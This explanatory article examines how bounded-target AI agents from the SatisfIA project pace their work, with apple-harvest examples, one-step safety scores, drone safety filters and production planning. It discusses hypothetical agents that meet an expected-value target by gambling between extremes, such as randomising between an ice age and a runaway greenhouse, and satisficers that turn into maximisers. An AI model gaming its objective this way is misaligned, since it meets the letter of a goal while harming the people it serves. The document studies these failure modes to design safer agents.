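# Pacing effort over time in agents that must hit a bounded target by a deadline

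## What is an agent with a bounded target and a deadline?

An agent with a bounded target must bring some quantity to a set value, or into a set range, and gains nothing by going further. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. A water company that has to fill a reservoir to a given level before summer has a bounded target and a deadline, and so does a household robot with a week to collect fourteen apples. Such an agent can usually choose to do the work early, late, or a little at a time. Economists, production planners and project managers have long studied this choice, which is called pacing. Pacing matters in AI safety because some researchers want to give AI systems bounded targets instead of quantities to maximise, and simple rules meant to keep such a system moderate can push its most extreme actions to the first or last steps.

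Suppose an agent has seven days to end up with fourteen more apples than it started with. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, so its stock changes by between −6 and +6. Its initial store is large enough that it never runs out. This example comes from Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, part of a series on AI agents that do not maximise an objective.

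### As many as possible, at least fourteen, exactly fourteen

Counting whole apples only, there are 13⁷, or about 62.7 million, possible schedules for the week. If the goal is as many apples as possible, only the schedule with six apples every day succeeds. If the goal is at least fourteen, about 5.5 million schedules succeed, and if it is exactly fourteen, 965,644 do. The exact goal is stricter than the at-least goal, but it still leaves many schedules to choose from. It also rules out the schedule that yields 42 apples, which the at-least goal allows.

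Heitzig represents every policy (a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation) as a point in a space of many dimensions. Typically, only one policy or very few maximise a given quantity. The policies that bring an expected total to a set value fill a slice with only one dimension fewer than the whole space, and a target range gives the slice some thickness.

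At-least goals have long been studied as satisficing. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon's essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", which argued that the classic rules of choice require calculations no human can do. Settling for good enough saves a person effort, but a capable machine may have little effort to save, and the maximising policy always counts as good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that for a program that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to meet its target.

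A commenter on that post, BruceyB, gave the example of an agent that needs nine paperclips in expectation. It tosses a coin and gets eight if it loses. If it wins, it is offered nine, and if it declines those, it is offered ten. An agent that accepts anything good enough takes the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. An agent that always holds out for the most expects 9 and meets the target. Other commenters wanted to cap the agent's utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth would be worth nothing to it. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function.

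Armstrong (2017), in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, described a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which must keep the expected value of some quantity between two limits. Maximising would in general carry it past the upper limit. But because the limits apply to an expectation, the agent can meet them by mixing an extreme policy with a useless one, as Armstrong pointed out in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). If the range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 meets the requirement, with an expected value of 0.9.

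SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works with bounded goals of this sort, which it calls aspirations. Its web page gives the example of an AI system that manages the climate and must keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A conventional design would instead maximise some function of temperature and GDP. The worry about maximising is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A bounded goal is usually easier to meet, and many policies meet it. The designers want the agent to use that freedom for safety, by picking a policy that looks harmless by other criteria.

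Choosing at random among adequate actions might already help a little. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the project's formal paper, that an action chosen this way is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. How much this helps depends on how rare harmful actions are among the adequate ones, which is a reason to add explicit safety criteria as well.

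### What the agent can still reach

An episode runs from the moment the agent receives a task to the deadline, and consists of steps (days, in the apple example). Each step changes the quantity in question by some amount, called the Delta. The Total is the sum of the Deltas over the episode. The aspiration is the value or range that the agent must make the *expected* Total match or fall within.

Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, explains why the target applies only to the expected Total with the example of a robot butler that shops for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so with $x$ apples in stock it sets the aspiration at $21+(5-x)$. If the butler brings two too few this week, next week's aspiration goes up by two, and over many weeks the misses should roughly cancel. Hitting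 the target on average is much less reassuring for a task that comes up only once.

The agent also needs a world model, which supplies the probability of each next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the expected Delta $\delta(s,a,s')$ that goes with it. The model must be finite and must never return to an earlier state. From it the agent works out the largest expected Total still within reach, starting at the deadline and going backwards:

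$$\overline V(s)=\max_a \overline Q(s,a),\qquad \overline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\delta(s,a,s')+\overline V(s')\big],$$

with $\overline V=0$ once the episode is over. Putting a minimum in place of the maximum gives the smallest reachable values, $\underline V$ and $\underline Q$. The two ends together make a feasibility interval: $[\underline V(s),\overline V(s)]$ for a state, and $[\underline Q(s,a),\overline Q(s,a)]$ for a state in which the agent has settled on action $a$. With one day left, the apple agent's interval is [−6, 6]. With two days it is [−12, 12], and at the start of the week it is [−42, 42]. No policy can achieve an expected Total outside the interval.

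### A correct and terrible solution

An agent can achieve any aspiration inside the interval with a simple policy. Let $p$ be the relative position of the aspiration in the interval. With probability $p$, the agent maximises for the whole episode, and otherwise it minimises throughout. For the apples, $p=(14+42)/84=2/3$, so the agent ends up with 42 more apples in two weeks out of three and 42 fewer in the remaining one. The average is 14, as instructed, but the agent misses that target by 28 or 56 apples every week. Heitzig gives a more harmful example, in which an AI system with the job of restoring the pre-industrial climate randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with carefully chosen odds.

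Suppose the agent instead tosses the coin afresh each day, harvesting six apples with probability 2/3 and eating six with probability 1/3. It still gains two apples a day on average, and the standard deviation of the Total falls from about 40 apples to about 15. But every action is now extreme, and the agent switches back and forth between harvesting and eating.

### The aspiration algorithm

The project's basic algorithm avoids both versions by carrying the aspiration from each step to the next. In state $s$, with aspiration $E(s)$, the agent does the following:

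1. For every action $a$ it sets an action-aspiration $E(s,a)$. This is $E(s)$ itself if the action's feasibility interval contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that interval ("clipping").
2. It picks an under-achieving action $a^-$, with $E(s,a^-)\le E(s)$, and an over-achieving action $a^+$, with $E(s,a^+)\ge E(s)$. The two may be the same action.
3. It takes $a^+$ with probability $p=\dfrac{E(s)-E(s,a^-)}{E(s,a^+)-E(s,a^-)}$ and $a^-$ otherwise. If the two action-aspirations are equal, any $p$ will do.
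4. It observes the next state $s'$ and places the new aspiration $E(s')$ at the same relative position in the interval of $s'$ that $E(s,a)$ had in the interval of the action it took.

Heitzig gives the example of a one-day shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market, it buys either three or six apples. The agent's aspiration in this example is 2.5.

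| Action | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks staying and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, which makes 2.5 on average. If one of the two is public transport, the agent takes it for certain, because that action's aspiration is already 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so when the agent reaches the market, where the interval runs from 3 to 6, it sets its new aspiration a quarter of the way up, at 3.75. The higher aspiration makes up for the one time in three that the agent arrives too late and gets nothing, since two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5.

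When an action's interval does not contain the aspiration, clipping sets the action-aspiration to an endpoint, and an agent that takes the action has to behave like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. In the shopping trip, this only means buying the smaller amount. The agent could avoid the endpoints by rescaling the aspiration into every action's interval, but Heitzig shows that this can make the total random. Suppose the agent has two days, can get at most one apple a day, and has a target of one apple. Clipping guarantees one apple, whereas rescaling makes the agent toss a coin each day, so it gets zero, one or two apples with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

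### The guarantee

If the world model predicts the transitions correctly and the initial aspiration lies in the starting state's feasibility interval, the algorithm makes the expected Total equal to the aspiration. The proof works backwards from the deadline, where nothing remains to be done and the claim is trivial. Suppose the claim holds for every state that could come next. Write $\lambda$ for the relative position of the action-aspiration in its interval. The expected Total after taking $a$ is then

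$$\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\delta(s,a,s')+\underline V(s')+\lambda\big(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\big)\Big]=\underline Q(s,a)+\lambda\big(\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\big)=E(s,a).$$

The first equality holds because the rescaling is linear, so averaging over the possible next states gives back the ends of the action's interval. Each candidate action therefore achieves its action-aspiration on average, and mixing the two with the $p$ from step 3 gives $E(s)$. The claim then holds one step earlier and, by induction, at every step back to the start.

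Nothing in this argument depends on which candidates the agent picks in step 2. The freedom that the project wants to use for safety sits there, and the guarantee puts no limit on the size of any single action. (The coin toss between maximising and minimising comes with exactly the same guarantee.)

Heitzig extends the algorithm from a single value to a range, and Dima and colleagues extend it to several quantities at once. A goal of reaching at least some value is then a range whose upper end is the maximum. Even with such a goal, the agent may depart from plain satisficing, because the algorithm can shrink the range along the way until its upper end is below what the agent could still achieve.

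### Remaining target and slack

In the apple example, an agent that eats six apples on day 1 can still reach any Total from −42 to 30, and one that harvests six can reach any Total from −30 to 42. Fourteen lies in both intervals and in the intervals for all the actions in between, so every action has an action-aspiration of 14 and the algorithm accepts any of them.

Suppose the agent harvests six. Fourteen lies 44/72 of the way up from −30 to 42. The next day's interval is [−36, 36], and the same relative position there is −36 + 44 = 8, or fourteen minus six. This happens whenever the world is predictable. An action then has only one possible next state, whose interval is the action's interval shifted down by the Delta, so the aspiration shifts down by the Delta too:

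$$E(s')=E(s,a)-\delta.$$

In a predictable world, as long as step 1 clips nothing, the calculations with intervals and relative positions reduce to subtraction. The new aspiration is the old one minus what the agent has just done, so it is the part of the target that remains.

The agent's remaining freedom is a separate quantity, called slack: the most the agent could still do before the deadline minus what it still has to do. With $n$ days left and a remaining target of $R$, the apple agent's slack is $6n-R$, which starts at 42 − 14 = 28. A day on which it harvests $a$ apples uses up $6-a$ of this. Full harvesting therefore uses no slack, an idle day uses six, and a day of eating six apples uses twelve. At a steady two apples a day, the slack falls by four each day and runs out exactly at the deadline. After four idle days the slack is 4, and the agent has to harvest at least two apples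 on the fifth day. Once the slack is gone, the only schedule that still meets the target is six apples a day until the deadline, so a safety criterion has no alternatives to choose between.

### Scoring an action now or with its consequences

On day 1 the agent has thirteen whole-number actions to choose from, all compatible with the target, and it needs some criterion for preferring one to another. Dima and colleagues distinguish two sorts. A myopic or one-step criterion uses only quantities that the algorithm already has at hand in the current step, such as the intervals and the aspirations. A farsighted criterion depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and the agent has to compute it with a backward recursion of its own. How close today's harvest comes to the limit of six is a one-step score. The largest daily harvest to expect over the rest of the week, today included, would be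 a farsighted one. ("Myopic" here describes the way of scoring an action, not an agent that cares only about immediate reward.)

The two sorts of criterion can disagree even on a one-day shopping trip. Suppose the household wants the number of apples to vary as little as possible. The project's papers discuss a one-step stand-in that takes little computation, which is to prefer actions whose action-aspiration is close to the current aspiration. Public transport gets a perfect score because both values are 2.5. But it yields no apples a third of the time, three apples half of the time and six apples one time in six, a variance of 4.25. Mixing walking and staying at home scores worse, yet it yields three apples five times out of six and otherwise none, a variance of 1.25. A farsighted criterion would compare the two variances directly, which requires the agent to know before leaving the house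 how it will act at the market.

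## Why do one-step rules push extreme actions to the start or the end?

Heitzig tries three one-step scores on the apple example, where a lower score is better. The first score is about hitting the target reliably. Heitzig intends the other two to keep the agent away from extreme actions, but in the example the agent still either harvests as much as it can straight away or leaves almost everything to the last three days.

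### Squared deviation of aspiration (SDA)

SDA is the stand-in for variance from the shopping trip, written as a formula:

$$\mathrm{SDA}(s,a)=\left(\frac{E(s,a)-E(s)}{\overline V(s)-\underline V(s)}\right)^2$$

If the agent chooses randomly between two actions with very different action-aspirations, the Total has to vary, so keeping both action-aspirations close to the current aspiration should usually reduce the variance.

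In the apples example, SDA is zero for every action that keeps fourteen within reach, which includes all thirteen actions on day 1. It is also zero at every step of each of the 965,644 schedules that end on exactly fourteen. An agent that minimises SDA can therefore work early, late or steadily, and its timing must depend on something else.

Heitzig has two reservations about strictly minimising SDA. Late in an episode there may be only one action with a score of zero, or none, so safety criteria can't influence the choice. And many members of the project suspect that some randomness makes an agent safer.

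### Squared extremity of aspiration (SEA)

SEA penalises actions that leave the aspiration near one end of the feasibility interval, where the agent would have to behave almost like a maximiser or a minimiser:

$$\mathrm{SEA}(s,a)=4\left(\lambda-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is again the relative position of the action-aspiration in the action's feasibility interval, so the score is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. Heitzig hoped that an agent with aspirations near the middle would also act moderately.

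Suppose $n$ days are left, including today, and $R$ apples are still to come. If the agent harvests $a$ today and the target stays within reach, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SEA}=\left(\frac{R-a}{6(n-1)}\right)^2.$$

The fraction in brackets is the share of the later days' capacity needed to finish the task. On day 1, harvesting six scores (8/36)² ≈ 0.05, idling scores (14/36)² ≈ 0.15 and eating six scores (20/36)² ≈ 0.31. The agent harvests six because this leaves the least to do later. On day 2 it has eight apples to go and harvests six again, and on day 3 it takes the last two, so the schedule is 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. Heitzig leaves open whether harvesting six apples is unsafe, but the score was supposed to prevent this sort of action.

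(The zero on day 7 needs a tie-break. On the last day every action's interval is a single point, and by Heitzig's convention the relative position is then 1/2, so all actions score zero. Using SDA to break the tie makes the agent rest.)

Many electric cars charge this way. *Aggregate Peak EV Charging Demand* (2024) describes the default strategy, also called "dumb charging", in which the car draws maximum power from the moment someone plugs it in until the battery reaches the desired level.

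### Squared extremity of Delta (SED)

SEA looks at what remains to be done, so the obvious repair is to score today's action directly. SED has the same form as SEA, but with the relative position $\mu$ of the action's expected Delta between the smallest and the largest Delta available today:

$$\mathrm{SED}(s,a)=4\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

For the apples this is $(a/6)^2$, which is lowest when the agent does nothing. The agent idles for the first four days because it can still collect fourteen apples afterwards. If it also idled on day 5, it could collect at most twelve. Idling is still the lowest-scoring under-achieving action, with an action-aspiration of 12. The lowest-scoring action that reaches 14 is a harvest of two, and step 3 of the aspiration algorithm gives it a probability of (14 − 12)/(14 − 12) = 1. Twelve apples then remain for two days, so the agent has to harvest six on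 each. The full schedule is 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6.

Heitzig calls this procrastination. The delay serves no practical purpose in SED, though it can elsewhere. For example, the standard plan in evcc, a program that controls car charging, charges in the hours just before departure so that the battery is still warm when the driver leaves.

### Adding the two scores

Since one score leads to early extremes and the other to late ones, Heitzig also tries their sum. In the post, the agent compares $(R-a)^2+a^2$ for each possible harvest $a$. On day 1, six apples give 64 + 36 = 100 and five give 81 + 25 = 106, so the agent still harvests six. Over the next three days it harvests four, two and one. The post's sum for the third day has a minus sign where it needs a plus. With one apple to go, harvesting and waiting score the same, so the agent randomises until it has the apple or the last day arrives.

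This arithmetic leaves out the scaling in the two formulas, and the scaling turns out to matter a lot. With it, the sum on day 1 is

$$\left(\frac{14-a}{36}\right)^2+\left(\frac a6\right)^2,$$

which is about 1.05 for a harvest of six and 0.15 for an idle day. The agent now idles on day 1, and working through the week gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 (or 5 and then 4 at the end, because these tie). So the sum of SEA and SED as Heitzig defines them back-loads, while the version in the worked example front-loads. Both agents still do much more on some days than on others.

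### What happens to the slack

These schedules result from the slack, which falls each day by six minus the harvest. The table tracks the slack through the week under each rule and compares the results with a steady harvest of two apples a day. The sum of squares roughly measures how uneven a schedule is, since one harvest of six adds as much to it as nine harvests of two.

| Rule | Harvest, days 1 to 7 | Slack at the start of each day | Largest harvest | Sum of squares |
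|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28, 24, 18, 12, 6 | 6 | 76 |
| SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 28, 22, 16, 10, 4, 0, 0 | 6 | 76 |
| Sum without scaling (last apple on day 5) | 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 26, 22, 17, 12, 6 | 6 | 58 |
| Sum with scaling | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 28, 22, 17, 12, 7, 3, 1 | 5 | 48 |
| Two a day | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 | 2 | 28 |

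An agent that minimises SED loses six units of slack on each quiet day. SED does not penalise this loss, so the agent keeps using up slack until only the last actions remain to meet the target. An agent that minimises SEA instead preserves slack, because SEA is low when the rest of the task takes up little of the remaining capacity. The only way to lose no slack on a given day is to harvest at the limit, so this agent does so from the start.

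Squaring doesn't help in either case. It penalizes large actions disproportionately more than small ones, but the agent only compares actions for the same day. On day 1, zero apples gives the lowest SED, and it would also give the lowest plain distance. Squaring could help only if the agent added up the squares over several days.

If this explanation is right, extra time shouldn't help these agents, and it doesn't. With thirty days instead of seven, the SEA agent still harvests six, six and two apples and then rests for 27 days. The SED agent rests for 27 days and then harvests two, six and six. A steady agent could reach the same total by averaging less than half an apple a day.

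Building up slack early can make sense, though, when later demand is uncertain. *Smoothed Least-Laxity-First Algorithm for EV Charging* (Chen, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea, called laxity, which is the time a car has left at the charging station minus the time it would need at full power. A station can meet every car's demand only if no car's laxity ever becomes negative. The apple agent starts with a laxity of four and two thirds days, because fourteen apples take two and a third days at full speed. At each step, the charging algorithm raises the lowest laxity among the connected cars, using as much power as the station can supply or the cars can take. It front-loads the charging on purpose, because the station doesn't know which cars will arrive later. The apple agent doesn't have this uncertainty, so it gains nothing by rushing early.

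### What the rule would need to know

Heitzig concludes that the failures come mainly from the "one-step nature" of the scores, which do not anticipate later actions. This is right about SEA, SED and both versions of their sum. More specifically, the sums include a term for the rest of the week but give it the wrong weight.

If the agent harvests $a$ today and spreads the rest evenly over the next $n-1$ days, the squares of the later harvests add up to $(R-a)^2/(n-1)$. On day 1, a harvest of two leaves twelve apples for six days, so the correct figure is 144/6 = 24. The sum without scaling has 144 instead, which would be correct if only one day remained after today. The agent always acts as if that were the case, so it takes half of the remaining apples each day, up to its limit of six. The sum with scaling (multiplied by 36 to make it comparable) has 144/36 = 4, the square of a single later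 harvest. This includes only one of the six later harvests, so postponing looks much better than it is.

The repair is to multiply SEA by the number of days after today before adding SED. On day 1 this gives, again after multiplying by 36,

$$a^2+\frac{(14-a)^2}{6},$$

which is 28 for two apples and about 29.2 for one or three. The agent harvests two, and it does so again on each later day.

Taking the larger of the two scores instead of their sum also gives the same result, and Heitzig's post lists this among the possible ways of combining scores. For a harvest of two on day 1, SEA is (12/36)² and SED is (2/6)², so both are 1/9. A smaller harvest raises SEA and a larger one raises SED, so the agent chooses two. The same calculation gives two on every later day.

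Both of these rules are still myopic by Dima and colleagues' definition, because they use only the agent's current intervals and aspirations. (The agent can work out the number of remaining days from the width of an interval.) A one-step rule can therefore pace the work well if the current quantities contain enough information about later, so it is a little too strong to blame the one-step form itself.

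In the apple example they do, because all the days are alike and nothing unexpected happens. Suppose instead that after today the orchard is open on only three of the six remaining days, and that the agent can harvest or eat up to twelve apples on each of those. The feasibility intervals stay the same, since three times twelve is also 36. But twelve remaining apples now mean three harvests of four instead of six harvests of two, which raises the sum of squares for the rest of the week from 24 to 48. To keep the total sum of squares low, the agent should harvest three or four apples today instead of two, but it can't work this out from the intervals.

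The agent needs the cost-to-go, which is the cost of finishing the remaining target from the next state onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the best action at each step as the one that minimises the immediate cost plus the optimal cost-to-go of the next state. The agent still picks one action at a time, but it accounts for later steps through the second term, which it computes backwards from the end. SED includes only the immediate cost, while SEA includes only a crude version of the cost-to-go.

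### A test with drones

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the diagnosis on safety filters, which check each command from a controller and correct it if it would break a safety condition. The standard filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition at that moment. It resembles SED in keeping the current action small and ignoring what will follow.

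In the simulations, a drone flies past two spherical obstacles to a goal in 90 steps. The cost of a correction is the square of its size. The researchers compared the standard filter with three others. The first, from earlier work by Alipour Shahraki and Lessard, accounts for the future cost of the flying task, but with an estimate that ignores the obstacles. The second, which is the new filter, uses a neural network trained to estimate the future cost of the corrections. The third plans 15 steps ahead each time.

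| Filter | Mean total cost, 100 starting points | Largest cost of a single step, one example flight | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction now | 200.5 | 14.0 | 0.31 ms |
| With future task cost, without obstacles | 188.8 | 13.2 | 0.50 ms |
| With learned cost-to-go of corrections | 101.3 | 10.6 | 3.31 ms |
| 15-step planning | 83.8 | 6.2 | 24.97 ms |

At the start of the example flight, the controller's command was acceptable, so the standard filter left it unchanged. The new filter made a small correction there (0.72). Over the whole flight, it made less than half as much correction as the standard filter (93.6 against 218.0) and kept the drone at least 22 centimetres from the obstacles, compared with 6 for the standard filter. Its total correction was smaller than the standard filter's from all 100 starting points. The drone avoided collisions with all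 four filters.

The filter in the second row also has information about the future, but about the wrong cost, and it saves only about 6%. Likewise, an agent that is supposed to avoid extreme actions would need a forecast of its own later extreme actions, and a forecast of whether it will reach the target can't replace that.

Unlike the apple agent, the drone has no total to complete, and by steering early it can avoid much of the later correction. The apple agent has to collect fourteen apples whatever it does, so looking ahead can only change when it collects them. The drone results therefore support the general point about one-step rules, but they don't test the effect of a deadline.

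Daily advertising budgets are a closer match in that respect. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) compares a planning method with two simpler bidding rules in simulated auctions. The simpler rules tended to use up the budget before the day ended, and the paper suggests lack of planning as a possible reason. This is weak evidence because the paper does not isolate that cause.

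### Does it help to choose at random?

Heitzig advises against strictly minimising any of these scores, including combinations of them. Every list of safety criteria may have gaps, and an agent that minimises a flawed score is back to optimising a misspecified objective. Instead, it should draw its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,\times\,\text{score}}.$$

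This is softmin selection, which comes close to strict minimising when $\beta$ is large and makes all actions equally likely when $\beta=0$. Heitzig suggests setting $\beta$ by fixing the odds between the most and least likely actions. Dima and colleagues also recommend softmin selection, with a weighted sum of several criteria as the score.

Softmin selection does not solve the timing problem. With SED, eating some number of apples scores exactly the same as harvesting that number. The average harvest is therefore zero for any value of $\beta$ as long as every action keeps the target within reach, which is certain on the first two days. After two days the agent still needs fourteen more apples on average, just like the agent that strictly minimises SED. Under the same condition, SDA gives all thirteen actions the same score and therefore the same probability, so the average harvest is again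 zero. SDA is therefore neutral about timing only if the agent minimises it and something else breaks the ties sensibly.

With SEA, randomising weakens the rush at the start. If the most likely action is ten times as likely as the least likely one, the average harvest on day 1 is about 2.3 apples; if it is a hundred times as likely, the average is about 3.6. The average of 2.3 is close to the ideal of two, but the agent reaches it by acting erratically, with a 17% chance of harvesting six apples that day and a 20% chance of eating some.

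Randomising can spoil even a rule that works. An agent that strictly minimises the larger of SEA and SED harvests two apples a day. If it uses softmin selection with odds of ten to one, its average harvest on day 1 drops to less than 0.1 apples, and even at a thousand to one it is only about 0.3. This happens because the available actions are centred on zero, while the task requires two apples a day. On day 1, idling scores 0.15, hardly worse than the 0.11 for harvesting two apples, so the agent idles or eats apples nearly as often as it makes progress. Softmin selection itself therefore tends to cause delay, at least when the agent can undo its work as easily as do it.

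On the last day, the aspiration algorithm can also make the agent certain to miss its target. Suppose the agent needs two more apples, and the two candidate actions it draws are to harvest nothing and to harvest six. The algorithm then picks six with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. This gives two apples on average, but neither action meets the target.

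## What schedule does an agent choose when it can see the whole episode?

An agent can compare whole schedules by adding up the cost of each day's work. If the cost function is the same every day and convex, meaning that each extra apple harvested in a day adds more to the cost than the last, the best way to collect fourteen apples in seven days is to harvest two a day. This schedule is easy to derive, but the problem gets harder when part of the work has an earlier deadline or when nobody knows the exact cost function.

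### Why the best pace is even

Suppose an agent picks four apples on Tuesday and one on Friday, and the cost of each day is the square of its harvest. The fourth apple on Tuesday adds 16 − 9 = 7 to the total cost, while a second apple on Friday would add only 4 − 1 = 3. Moving one apple from Tuesday to Friday therefore saves 4. The agent can keep making such moves until the marginal cost, which is the cost of a little more work, is the same on every day. If all days have the same strictly convex cost function, equal marginal costs mean equal harvests.

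If the days differ, the agent should still equalise the marginal costs, but the harvests will no longer be equal. Suppose it rains on two of the seven days, and harvesting $a$ apples in the rain costs $2a^2$ instead of $a^2$. The agent does best to harvest about 2.33 apples on each dry day and half as many on each rainy day. The total cost is then 32.7, compared with 36 for two apples a day.

Working backwards from the deadline gives the same even pace, and also the cost-to-go. With one day left and $R$ apples to collect, the agent has to harvest all of them, at a cost of $R^2$. With two days left it should harvest half on each, which costs $R^2/2$. Now suppose that the best schedule for a remainder $R$ over $n-1$ days costs $R^2/(n-1)$. With $n$ days left, the agent has to minimise

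$$a^2+\frac{(R-a)^2}{n-1}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=(R-a)/(n-1)$, so $a=R/n$. Substituting this back gives a cost of $R^2/n$, so by induction the cost-to-go of a remainder $R$ over $m$ days is $R^2/m$. Whenever the target can be met, $R/n$ is at most six, so the schedule stays within the daily limit.

The repaired sum of SEA and SED uses the same expression. Multiplying it by $n-1$ gives $(n-1)a^2+(R-a)^2$ and does not change where its minimum is, so the unscaled sum would also have worked with a weight of $n-1$ on today's square.

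The formula $R^2/m$ also shows how much delay adds to the cost-to-go. With fourteen apples left, the cost-to-go is 28 at the start of the week and rises to about 32.7, 39.2, 49 and 65.3 after one, two, three and four idle days. The first idle day adds less than 5, and the fourth adds more than 16. SED, the one-step score for extreme actions, penalizes neither.

An agent can follow this policy without storing a plan. Each morning it divides the remaining apples by the remaining days, so if it can't work on day 1, it harvests 2⅓ apples a day from then on.

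For whole apples, *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (Akhil and Sundaresan, 2016) describes a greedy method that assigns one apple at a time to the day where it adds the least cost. The first apple on any day adds 1 to the total cost, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so every day gets a second apple before any day gets a third. With a target of sixteen, two days would get a third apple, and it wouldn't matter which two.

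### Requirements along the way

A factory usually has to deliver something every month, so reaching the right total by the end of the year is not enough. Modigliani and Hohn (1955), in *Production Planning Over Time*, asked how a firm should schedule production to meet known requirements in each period at the lowest cost, including storage. They gave a general solution and a graphical method for finding it, under cost assumptions they called "reasonable". Convex production costs are plausible for a factory because a limited workforce may have to work overtime, as Vidal, Gribel and Jaillet (2017) point out in *Separable Convex Optimization with Nested Lower and Upper Constraints*.

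Suppose the household needs nine of the fourteen apples by the end of day 3. At two a day the agent would have only six by then. The best it can do is to harvest three a day for three days and then spread the other five apples over four days, at 1.25 a day. The sum of squares is 33.25, compared with 28 without the extra requirement. (If the apples have to be whole, the last four days get two, one, one and one in any order, and the sum is 34.)

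The marginal costs are no longer equal, since one more apple adds more to the total cost on the first three days than on the last four. But the agent can't postpone any of the first nine apples beyond day 3 without breaking the requirement, and bringing later apples forward would raise the total cost. In general, a schedule is optimal exactly when no permitted shift of a little work between two days lowers the total cost. Akhil and Sundaresan give this condition, which goes back to Groenevelt.

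When unit costs rise with the rate of production, the existing methods for planning production needed complicated iterations. Johnson (1957), in *Sequential Production Planning Over Time at Minimum Cost*, found a "surprisingly simple solution" that matched a common-sense technique some businesses already used. One rule that fits this description is to take the required units in order of their due dates and make each one in the cheapest slot still open before it is due. With squared costs, this rule puts the first nine apples on days 1 to 3, three on each day. The remaining five all go to days 4 to 7, because the first apple on one of those days costs 1 and the second costs 3, while a fourth apple on any of the first three days would cost 7.

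Storage costs change the best pace. Suppose only the final target of fourteen applies, and each apple costs one unit for each night in store before the deadline. The best harvests are then 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Harvesting an apple a day later saves one unit of storage cost, which exactly offsets the higher marginal cost of harvesting on that day. A gently rising schedule therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent is short-sighted.

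An agent may need to know only part of the future to choose its best action now. Lee and Orr (1977), in *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem*, define the planning horizon as the shortest interval that determines the best current decision. With nine apples due by day 3, the agent should harvest three today whether the final target is fourteen or twenty. Only a final target above 21 would require a faster start. Lieber (1973), in *An Extension to Modigliani and Hohn's Planning Horizons Results*, traced such horizons to moments when stock is zero, where the inventory cost function has a kink. Lee and Orr showed that a full warehouse can also create them.

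### Pulling a string tight

When there are many requirements, the problem is easier to see on a graph, with days on the horizontal axis and the cumulative harvest on the vertical axis. The requirements set a lower limit on the running total. There may also be an upper limit, for example because storage space is scarce or few apples are ripe. For a factory, Vidal and colleagues calculate the lower limit as cumulative demand minus the initial stock, and the upper limit as the lower limit plus the storage capacity. A schedule is a path between the two limits, and its slope on each day is that day's pace.

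The best schedule follows the path of a string fixed at the starting point and the final target, then pulled tight between the limits. In the example, the lower limit has a pin at nine apples on day 3. A straight string from zero to fourteen would pass day 3 at six, below the pin, so the tight string bends over it. Its slope is 3 apples a day before the pin and 1.25 after it.

Akhil and Sundaresan credit this construction to Veinott and describe a fast algorithm for it when there are only lower limits. The algorithm goes through the pins in order and drops every pin at which the slope would increase, rechecking earlier pins after each removal. Suppose the household also needs eleven apples by day 5. The slope would be 1 between the pins on days 3 and 5 and 1.5 after that, so the algorithm drops the new pin. The requirement makes no difference because the agent will have 11.5 apples by then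 anyway.

An upper limit bends the string the other way. Suppose only two apples ripen by the end of day 2, and the household needs eleven by day 5 and fourteen by day 7. The tight string runs to the upper limit on day 2, then to the lower limit on day 5, and then to the end, so the daily harvests are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

In a taut string, the pace can rise only where the string touches the upper limit, and fall only where it touches the lower limit. Meroi, Massri and colleagues (2026) list this among the string's basic properties in *Optimal Approximate Quantum Conversion from a Taut-String Principle in Majorization-Based Resource Theories*, which applies taut strings to quantum states. Pulling the string tight would straighten any bend that touched neither limit.

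Neither one-step schedule can be optimal for a strictly convex cost that is the same every day. The agent that minimises SED harvests 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 and 6 apples, so its pace rises although nothing stopped it from working earlier. The agent that minimises SEA, the score that penalises leaving much to do, harvests 6, 6, 2 and then nothing, so its pace falls although nothing was due early.

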